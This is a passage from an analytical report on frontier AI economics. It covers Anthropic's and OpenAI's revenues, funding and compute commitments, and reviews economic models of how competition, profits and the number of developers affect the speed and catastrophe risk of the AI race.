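Suppliers also depend on developers for sales. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of compute contracts that AIStockWire counts. Microsoft got $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to Corden (2026), in *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

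This dependence varies enormously between suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale, a data-centre company | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai, a cloud company | 39% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | 4.1% |
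| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale could hardly survive in its planned form without Anthropic, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google could fairly easily replace the revenue they get from it. These three also control the marketplaces through which Anthropic makes nearly half of its sales. A developer can therefore dictate terms to a small supplier much more easily than to a company that controls both computing capacity and access to customers.

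A superior model gives a developer bargaining power even with the largest companies, but only while it stays superior. Rivals now catch up within months, whereas Anthropic's minimum payments to Google run until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036. A developer that needs computing power in a bad year may have to accept terms that last long after its models have recovered.

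## Whether profits or investors pay for training runs

Much of the argument so far depends on developers paying for training runs with money from customers. If they do, a price war would cut training budgets within months. If investors and lenders pay instead, because they expect large profits later, a developer could keep racing for years on poor margins. Today's division of profits would then matter less than beliefs about who will earn profits in 2030.

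Companies differ a good deal in how they pay, and Anthropic went from relying on investors to relying on customers within about a year.

### Anthropic's first half of 2026

The October prospectus covers January to June 2026 in detail. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists the costs by type: $8.95 billion for compute, $3.15 billion for staff, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) divides them by purpose, with $2.4 billion for serving customers and another $9.7 billion for what Kahn describes as computing and infrastructure for research.

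That description can't be quite right, because the two sums add up to $12.1 billion and total spending on compute was $8.95 billion. Compute and staff together cost almost exactly $12.1 billion, so the $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay.

| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3bn |
| Serving customers | –$2.4bn |
| Research and training, probably with researchers' pay | –$9.7bn |
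| Sales, marketing and partners' fees | –$3.2bn |
| Everything else | –$1.7bn |
| Operating loss | –$0.7bn |

On these figures, Anthropic's revenue from customers covered its research spending. After paying the cost of serving customers and all its selling costs, Anthropic had $10.7 billion left, and it spent $9.7 billion of that on research.

The $2.4 billion cost of serving customers is the least certain number in the table. It implies a gross margin of 85%, which matches SemiAnalysis's estimate. But Kahn's growth rate implies that serving customers cost about $1.0 billion a year earlier, when revenue was $1.16 billion, for a margin of about 12%. Higher prices and more efficient computing could explain much of the jump, but so could a change in how much of its computing cost Anthropic classifies as research. Revenue covered 96% of total costs, which don't depend on that classification.

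Anthropic's cash flow was better than its operating result. Operations brought in $3.93 billion, partly because about $2.3 billion of its costs were share-based pay and donations that used no cash. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to the timing of customer and supplier payments, which may not help again. Tully notes that it spent only $482 million on equipment because other companies buy most of the chips it uses. About $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable.

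### When customers took over from investors

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Its compute alone cost 160% of revenue in 2025, or about $7.4 billion, so investors had to pay for a large part of it. In the last quarter of that year, Anthropic had 67 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, by Tully's figures. Subtracting the second-quarter figures for 2026 from those for the first half gives about $1.41 for the first quarter, so revenue rose above compute costs around the start of 2026.

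Tully counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at Anthropic, while Mowshowitz gives $131 billion, which may include other holdings. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, so these figures imply that it has used up a net of only $10 billion to $19 billion. Nearly half of the money raised came from a single round in May 2026, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By then, revenue from customers already covered its compute costs.

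The unspent money still matters because suppliers would be reluctant to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with a company that couldn't survive a bad year.

### How $441 billion and $900 billion can both be right

Journalists have published very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. Tully's headline in Fortune gives $441 billion, while Forlini's article in the same magazine is titled *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The latest official total is $900.9 billion, from a prospectus amendment described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The figures differ mainly because they count different contracts.

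| Total | Counted by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $276bn | Sean | minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $390bn | Kahn | the same three, at October's slightly lower figure, and SpaceX |
| $441bn | Tully | the 70% of seven contracts, worth $630bn, that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $475bn | Kahn | cloud contracts, including smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda |
| up to $750bn | Kahn | cloud contracts and leases of chips |
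| $895bn | Rijo | all purchase commitments and leases, 2 November |
| $901bn | EconoTimes | the same, 10 November |

Tully's and Mowshowitz's totals are compatible. The SpaceX deal, which either side can end at short notice, presumably accounts for most of the $189 billion gap between Tully's $441 billion and the full $630 billion. Zinner adds that Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but left this estimate out of its table of commitments. Adding it to the $630 billion gives $755 billion to $780 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure.

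The October prospectus left the official total blank, but the November amendments filled it in and included contracts signed after September. About half of the $901 billion falls between 2031 and 2045, which suggests long leases on buildings. Cape Fear Advisors found one such lease in the accounts of the data-centre company TeraWulf. It covers a site in Kentucky for twenty years.

### Setting the commitments against revenue

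These commitments are future operating costs, mostly rent on computers, so they should be compared with Anthropic's sales, which need to cover them and all its other costs. Its profit doesn't need to be as large as the commitments, because profit is what remains after those costs are paid.

EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need to take in about $122 billion over those twelve months. Revenue growth of 25% a quarter would be enough, and revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter.

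Anthropic's compute costs then rise, and it expects them to total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's payments, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year, and annual revenue would have to reach roughly $200 billion for compute to stay at the same share of it.

Customers have promised much less in return. Usage-based sales, which customers can cut quickly, made up 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue. Kahn puts the company's contracted but unearned revenue at about $10.8 billion in June. Anthropic has offered large customers lower prices to switch to fixed multi-year deals. In its prospectus, the company warns, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

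Amodei has explained that Anthropic must order computing years before it knows what revenue the computing will bring. Ordering too little would send customers to competitors, and ordering too much could leave the company unable to pay. Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This is prudent if the forecasts are sound, but nobody has much experience forecasting a business that grew fourteenfold in a year.

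The November offering added as much as $81 billion to Anthropic's reserves, less whatever went to existing shareholders. Anthropic could then have had about $212 billion, not counting a separate $26 billion share placement that EconoTimes reported was planned.

If Anthropic's revenue then stopped growing and its other costs stayed at the third quarter's rate, excluding the donation charge, it would fall short by about $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion in each year after that. Its reserves would last into 2030, or longer if it cancelled the SpaceX deal. So investors' money is now largely insurance against a badly wrong forecast.

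### OpenAI still needs investors

OpenAI's accounts are less complete, but investors clearly pay for much more of its work. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and Anthropic's was 1.7 times that. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $13.5 billion. Customers therefore paid for about 43% of OpenAI's costs that quarter, compared with 38% in 2025.

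| OpenAI | |
|---|---|
| Raised in March 2026 | $122bn |
| Raised in a further round by 6 November | about $11bn |
| Cash it expects to use up in 2026 | $45bn |
| Cash it expects to use up in 2027 | $40bn |
| Contracts with Microsoft and Oracle alone | $550bn |
| Cash on hand | missing |

The money raised in 2026 would cover OpenAI's cash use in both 2026 and 2027 if all of it arrives and the forecasts hold. But the $45 billion for 2026 is 80% more than OpenAI expected at the start of the year, and the same percentage error in 2027 would raise that year's figure to $72 billion.

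OpenAI's revenue has also fallen short of its plans. Annualised revenue, which the company projects from current subscriptions and recent usage, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. In October, press reports had said OpenAI expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Landymore and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, link the stagnation to a poor reception for OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI points to its fast-growing advertising business, but by 虎嗅网's figures advertising brings in only about $3 billion a year. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, so the immediate problem seems to be how much they spend.

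Investors have become more hesitant too. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and still struggled to fill it. It had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, eleven days before it released GPT-6.2, so that model can't have caused the initial difficulty. Later that month, investors put several times as much into Anthropic's offering. They evidently had money for AI developers but preferred the one whose customers already covered most of its costs.

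The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was selling shares that buyers could trade the next day, and its enormous offering may have taken money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Still, the comparison suggests that investors' profit expectations depend heavily on current results. Investors can believe in a developer through years of losses, but they seem to want its revenue to keep growing.

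### Alphabet pays from other businesses

Alphabet, Google's parent company, generated $48.4 billion of cash from its operations in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from advertising. It spent $24.0 billion on data centres and other equipment and had about $24.5 billion left, more than Anthropic's total costs in the third quarter of 2026.

These accounts can't show what a Gemini training run costs, because Alphabet's equipment also runs Search and YouTube and serves cloud customers, including Anthropic. They do show that Alphabet could pay for all this equipment with about half of its operating cash, whatever Gemini earned. Spending across the industry has risen since then, and Alphabet now plans to raise outside money as well.

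### The lenders behind the cloud

Anthropic can spend so little on equipment because other companies buy it first, often with borrowed money. One vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The debt appears in other companies' accounts, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

Suppose a cloud company borrows $40 billion to build a data centre and rents it to a developer for $12 billion a year over five years. The developer pays every bill from its customers' money, so it appears not to need lenders. But after the first year it has paid only $12 billion, and the cloud company's lenders are still owed most of their $40 billion. Their repayment relies on the developer's customers in the fourth and fifth years. Even a developer that covers its costs therefore depends on lenders expecting its future revenue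 to be high enough.

The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. This is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

The Bank also added up the existing debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, which came to just over $4 trillion (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). This is the amount the companies could have to pay, not a forecast of losses. Adding Anthropic's $901 billion would count some data centres twice, once when a cloud company leases or builds them and again when Anthropic rents them.

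The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The circularity comes partly from suppliers investing in their own customers. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. It also said that investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings. The committee did not predict that lending would stop, and it thought that AI investment had supported global growth.

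### Halved margins and closed markets

Developers could have less money for training if competition halved their margins or if investors stopped providing new capital. The effect of each depends on where a developer's money comes from. In the following invented example, two developers each have $38 billion a year for research and training, but one gets most of it from customers and the other from investors.

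| | Mostly customers | Mostly investors |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $40bn | $20bn |
| Sales and other costs | –$12bn | –$12bn |
| New money from investors | $10bn | $30bn |
| **Research and training** | **$38bn** | **$38bn** |
| If margins halve | $18bn | $28bn |
| If investors stop | $28bn | $8bn |
| If both happen | $8bn | nothing |

Halving the margin removes half of a developer's gross profit, while a halt in investment removes all the new money from investors. Halving the margin therefore reduces the budget more whenever gross profit is over twice what investors provide. In the example, the customer-funded developer loses 53% of its budget if margins halve and 26% if investors stop. The other developer loses 26% and 79%, respectively.

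Anthropic resembles the customer-funded developer, since it needs almost no new capital to cover its present costs. At the third quarter's rate, halved margins would cost it between $14 billion and $29 billion a year. Its reserves could cover the shortfall for several years, if its managers still believed that margins would recover. The company would have to pay for much of the computing anyway.

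The effect on the next training run would then depend on why margins fell. If customers used Claude as much as before at lower prices, serving them would take the same number of chips, but if they used it less, Anthropic would have spare chips for training. In either case, contracts already signed would partly protect the next run, and a cut would probably affect later runs more.

OpenAI is closer to the investor-funded developer, whatever its gross margin. Even if serving customers cost nothing, its gross profit would be about $50 billion a year. Halving that would take away $25 billion, which is less than the $40 billion of cash OpenAI expects to use up in 2027. Losing access to capital markets would therefore do more damage than halving its gross profit, though the money left from its March fundraising would delay the effect.

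Alphabet could withstand either shock better than both of them. But if lenders also stopped financing data centres, a developer with plenty of cash might find too few chips to rent. Franzen notes that Anthropic has already asked for more computing power than cloud providers were willing to supply.

The shocks could easily happen at the same time, because halved margins would make investors doubt future profits. That doubt would hurt developers that rely on investors' money before it hurt Anthropic.

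### What current profits can and can't explain

Customers' payments cover nearly all of Anthropic's current spending and somewhat less than half of OpenAI's. Money raised on the expectation of future profits covers most of the rest at OpenAI. Alphabet and Meta fund their AI spending mainly from advertising profits, so neither has had to wait for AI to earn back its cost.

Expectations matter much more for the next several years. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year already exceed its current revenue, and those after 2027 make sense only if its sales grow a great deal. Lenders and cloud companies have relied on the same forecast in building the data centres.

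A fall in developers' margins would therefore take time to slow frontier development. Existing contracts and reserves would pay for a training run or two at the best-funded companies, unless lenders lost confidence sooner. But current profits also influence whether anyone will sign the next contracts, as OpenAI's difficulties in November suggest. The division of profits today probably matters more for training runs near the end of the decade than for those in 2027.

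## What economic models say about money, the number of developers and risk

The division of profits affects three parts of economists' formal models of the frontier race. Gross profit and investors' money determine how much each developer can spend. Margins affect the number of developers, since those that can't pay for training runs drop out. Expected future profits make up much of the prize, which is the gain that goes to whoever wins the race.

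A long price war would probably leave developers with smaller budgets, fewer rivals and less to gain from winning the race. These changes don't all affect risk in the same direction, and economists disagree about some of these effects.

### A small contest

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that each of n developers has a budget R. It spends x on speed and the remaining R − x on safety. Its chance of winning is x divided by all developers' spending on speed. If it wins, it keeps the prize with probability (R − x)/R. Otherwise its AI fails and the prize is worth nothing. Its expected gain is therefore:

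prize × (x ÷ total speed) × (R − x) ÷ R

Suppose two developers have $30 billion each and one spends $10 billion on speed. If the other does the same, it has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a two-thirds chance of keeping the prize, so its expected gain is 33% of the prize. Spending $15 billion on speed would raise its chance of winning to 60% but lower its chance of keeping the prize to 50%, for an expected gain of 30%. Spending $5 billion would give it an expected gain of 28%. Each developer therefore does best by spending $10 billion when the other does, and neither can gain by changing its spending alone.

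With n developers, each with a budget of R, each developer spends R(n − 1)/(2n − 1) on speed. That is a third of the budget when there are two developers, two fifths when there are three, and nearly half when there are very many. The chance that the winner's AI fails equals the share of the budget spent on speed, so it rises from 33% to 40% when a third developer joins.

Neither the budget nor the prize changes this fraction. Doubling the prize doubles the value of every choice, so the best choice stays the same. Doubling the budget doubles spending on both speed and safety, so AI arrives sooner but is no safer.

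The result for budgets depends on how safety works. Suppose instead that a winner who has spent s billion dollars on safety keeps the prize with probability s/(s + 10), so that $10 billion gives even odds. Two developers would then choose as follows:

| Budget of each | Spent on speed | Spent on safety | Chance that the winner's AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $10bn | $10bn | 50% |
| $50bn | $30bn | $20bn | 33% |
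| $90bn | $60bn | $30bn | 25% |

Richer developers are now safer as well as faster, even though safety's share of their budget falls from a half to a third.

The two versions differ in how much safety work a faster developer needs. In the first, the chance of success equals safety spending divided by total spending on safety and speed, so a developer that doubles its spending on speed has to double its spending on safety to stay equally safe. In the second, the same $10 billion of safety spending gives an even chance of success however fast the developer moves. The second version is closer to the truth if most safety research carries over from one model to the next, and the first is closer if every more capable model brings new problems.

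Both versions leave out what a developer loses when a rival's AI fails. A large enough disaster would hurt every developer, and including that loss in the model changes the effect of extra money.

### When more money makes developers safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

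In some economic models of the race, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and conditional risk, the chance that AGI, once achieved, ends in catastrophe. The first version of the small contest gives the same result. With a pool of $60 billion, two developers spend a total of $20 billion on speed, while three spend a total of $24 billion, which leaves less for safety. This happens because a developer with more rivals starts with a smaller chance of winning, so the same increase in speed improves its chance by a larger proportion.

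The effect of making each firm richer depends on how many firms there are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, the danger is so high that achieving AGI has negative expected value, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

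More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They lower the conditional risk if there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it if there are more.

A plausible explanation is impatience. When AGI is worth having, firms skimp on safety partly to get it sooner, and a richer firm has less need to skimp because it will get AGI soon anyway. When AGI is likely to be a loss, firms have a reason to postpone it by holding back. If everyone has more resources, holding back postpones it by less, so firms hold back less.

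This partly supports the view that profits let developers be more cautious, but only when there are few developers. If a few developers lost income and all stayed in the race, AGI would arrive later and be more likely to cause a catastrophe. With many developers, the same loss would also delay AGI but make it safer. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical number of developers, because that depends on how likely and how harmful a catastrophe would be.

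Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. That might make the race safer, but people who fear concentrated control would see a different danger in a small group of government-backed developers.

### A race of 18 months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three developers. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

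Safety knowledge builds up every month, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to that level's dangers. In Gan's main case, going slower is much safer on balance.

At the end, one of the three developers wins a commercial prize. Arriving first makes a developer more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

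Gan compares racing with a common rule, which sets one research share for every developer to maximise their joint value.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, if speed didn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
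| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule that allows 12 months' delay at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost stops capability research at first. The race still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. By then the developers would have nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, so even a tiny share of it would support a lot of research. Companies might not build all those chips if AI improved so slowly, and the race would then last even longer under the common rule.

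Developers race for two reasons besides ordinary impatience. One is the hazard externality, the danger that a developer's speed creates for others, which it ignores because the harm would not fall on it. With three equal developers, each counts its own third of the loss from a catastrophe but not the two thirds that would fall on its rivals. The other reason is competition for the prize, since every month a developer gains raises its odds of winning and lowers its rivals' odds.

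Gan measures how much a month's delay must improve safety before a developer will accept it. The cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of danger, or hazard, added up over the race. Under the common rule, developers accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing developer accepts it only if the reduction is at least about 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of that threshold, the hazard externality for 0.005 and the contest for 0.075.

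The extra risk has two causes, the contest and the hazard externality, and the share attributed to the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes 39%, because developers that count all the danger they create already race much less. The average of the two figures is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality explains more than half of the gap.

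These percentages are much less reliable than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their compute on research. The model shows how strongly the prize would have to attract developers to produce such a race, but it can't show how strongly it attracts them in reality.

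The choice of scenario matters too, because if catastrophe at full speed were less likely than about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would push developers past the assumed speed even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were between 5% and 10%, though these were not specifically about a race at full speed.

### Whether more developers make the race worse

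In Gan's main case, each additional developer makes all the others race harder. Each developer is then responsible for a smaller part of the total danger, so it takes less of that danger into account, and it has one more rival to win the prize from. The cumulative hazard that a month's delay must remove rises from 0.050 with two developers to 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four.

Part of this comes from how Gan counts danger. Gan assumes that when all developers move at the same speed, total danger is the same however many there are, so each one contributes less when another joins. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as the field grows. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five, because more developers are doing dangerous work.

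Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In the model, a single developer is fairly careful, two rivals are the most reckless, and further rivals make everyone more careful. Developers choose how far to restrict their technology, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted one. With more rivals, each developer expects a smaller part of the prize, and loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to decide who wins. A catastrophe would harm each developer as much as before, so loosening restrictions becomes less attractive.

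This holds when developers value winning much less than avoiding a catastrophe. Even then, they can be extremely reckless if a small technological advantage nearly always decides the contest. The developer that values winning most also determines how careful the others are, because they gain nothing by being more careful than it is.

Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* with two other economists, so the disagreement reflects different assumptions more than a dispute between people. In that later model, firms share a limited pool of resources, and adding firms diverts some of it from safety to speed. In the 2025 model, restrictions have no direct cost and money plays no part. The later assumption seems more realistic for developers that must choose between using their chips for safety research and for training.

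A developer's failure can also leave the remaining developers with more resources, as well as reducing the number of rivals. When Inflection, Adept and Character.AI fell behind, larger companies hired many of their researchers. Only Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model allows for both changes.

### Copying, restraint and required safety work

In Gan's version of the extreme case mentioned in the discussion of thin margins, where every rival learns of every finding immediately, developers slow to the pace of the common rule. The contest disappears because no developer can get ahead, so speed no longer improves its odds of winning. The hazard externality disappears too, because a developer that advances also moves all the others forward and brings the shared danger closer without gaining any private advantage.

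Actual copying is far from this ideal. The best open-weight models appear months after closed ones, and their publishers usually keep some methods private, so a developer can still profit from a lead while it lasts. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals that benefit from published findings, and the danger from people who remove a downloaded model's safeguards. The result suggests that faster copying weakens the race, but it doesn't show that publishing everything would be safe.

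One developer's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds all developers. In Gan's model of three developers, if one cuts the share of its compute used for research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three were held to the same limit. If the one developer cuts its share only to 10%, the other two reduce theirs to 46% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%.

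When one of three developers shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each developer would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. They also find that a public project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect on private developers.

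In Gan's model, requiring more safety work lowers the risk much further when combined with a common rule on speed. If all three developers had to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they would raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. Gan expects the White House accord to leave the race as fast as before because it concerns safety controls and audits, not speed.

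In Gan's model, developers earn nothing from customers during the race. They give customers compute, but their payoff is only what the company is worth at the end. A price war today would therefore not change their budgets or plans unless it also reduced that final value.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models one developer with customers but no rivals. It examines where a regulator should find extra compute for the developer's safety work. Taking it from customers reduces the service they receive, while taking it from capability research delays better models. Concentrating the extra safety work early, with compute taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of their average service during the period. Once capability research uses more than about 64%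 of compute, customers lose less if the compute comes from research instead. According to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that it could take more from research. However, Gan counts only what customers lose, not the income the developer gives up.

### Profits earned during the race

In two models by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, developers earn money while they are still developing AI. The earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently. A firm compares the percentage by which further progress would raise its future profits with the danger that this progress adds. If another month would raise future profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance of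 catastrophe is 5%, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

Because the firm weighs gains and losses as percentages of its profits, doubling those profits at every stage would not change its choice. It would gain twice as much from continuing but also lose twice as much in a catastrophe. In this model, a rich developer is no more reckless than a poor one unless its profits also grow faster with each advance.

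Developers' public statements fit the case in which each would stop if the others did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In the model, two rational firms that trust each other and see each other's decisions immediately always stop by a certain point. If each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or thinks its rival might never stop, both may keep going until disaster.

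In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and start again. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and danger arises when the best AI model gets ahead of it. Firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety knowledge if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Whether two firms do better by racing or by keeping pace with safety work depends partly on how fast their profits would grow. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4% a year if they raced and by 2% if they both kept pace with safety work. They would then do better by holding back together if racing carried a risk of disaster of more than about 2% a year. If competition passed most of the benefit of better models on to customers, profits would grow little in either case, and a smaller risk would be enough to make holding back the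 better choice. Each firm might still want to get ahead alone, so thin margins wouldn't guarantee restraint.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its newest model for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Such a lag is realistic, since Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about two months before it announced one in April 2026.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, suggests that developers may take more risks when they know exactly how capable their rivals are, because they can then judge how hard they have to race. But promptly seeing that a rival has stopped lets a developer stop too.

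*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter players from trying to go first. The catastrophe would hit every player whoever caused it, so it lowers the value of going first and of going second equally and doesn't affect the choice between them. By contrast, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can be deterred because they can both stop, which removes the danger instead of leaving it to a rival.

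### Releasing a model too early

Racing also affects what developers do with a finished model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release a possibly unsafe AI product immediately or test it first. An early release reveals whether the product is unsafe, and the firm can then withdraw it. By then it may have done serious harm, and the firm pays for only part of that harm. Testing is less dangerous but may give the wrong result, and a firm that waits while its rival releases ends up with a smaller market share.

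Both firms may release early even when they would earn more in total by waiting. This is more likely when going first brings a larger advantage or when the two products use similar technology. Products built on similar technology are more often both safe, and being first matters most when the rival also has a safe product to sell. Sometimes each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, but both rush because they fear missing out.

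Competition can also make early release too rare. When tests are poor and the technologies are similar, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's early release. This happens at higher levels of danger than those at which firms rush to release. If the danger is higher still, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

Choi and colleagues also derive a condition that depends on how developers and customers divide the benefits. A single firm's decision is right for society when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of customers' benefit to its own profit. As an invented example, suppose a safe product gives customers $30 billion of benefit and the developer $10 billion of profit, while an unsafe one does $40 billion of harm. The developer should then be liable for $10 billion of the harm, which leaves $30 billion it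 doesn't pay for and makes both ratios three.

If competition lowered prices so that customers received $35 billion of the benefit and the developer only $5 billion, the right liability would fall to $5 billion. A developer that still had to pay $10 billion would be too cautious, because it would bear a quarter of the harm but receive only an eighth of the benefit. With two firms, this rule can align their joint interest with society's, but a large advantage from going first can still make each of them hurry.

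### Making the prize smaller

If the prize makes developers hurry, they could agree in advance to share it. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away much of any extremely large profits from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI more fairly.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, each developer has a level of capability and gives up some speed for safety. The fastest developer wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Enmity measures how much developers mind losing, and is the same for all of them. At 0, a developer considers a rival's victory as good as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

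When each developer knows the others' capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, that chance is 25%. A larger lead makes the winner safer, which fits Anthropic's argument that a lead gives it room for caution. More competitors make disaster more likely, because the top two will usually be closer together.

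The windfall clause works by lowering enmity. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and developers value the donated money at 60% of what it would be worth to them as profit. Losing is then less bad compared with winning, so effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the winner's chance of avoiding disaster rises to 40%. If developers promised five sixths of the prize, that chance would reach 100%.

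The donations help only if the losers care where the money goes. If they saw no value in the donations, the clause would reduce the value of winning and the value of a rival's win by the same proportion, and developers would be just as reckless as before.

Bova and colleagues find that developers often benefit from such a clause themselves, especially when the race is dangerous, because a smaller share of a safe prize can be worth more than a large share of one that will probably be lost. They suggest that the promise should take effect only once every competitor has signed. The clause could be hard to enforce, because a company rich enough to trigger it might also be powerful enough to resist a court. It also has little effect on developers that want to win for power rather than money.

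Gan calculates how much the gap between winning and losing could matter, keeping the number of developers at three and changing only the size of the prize.

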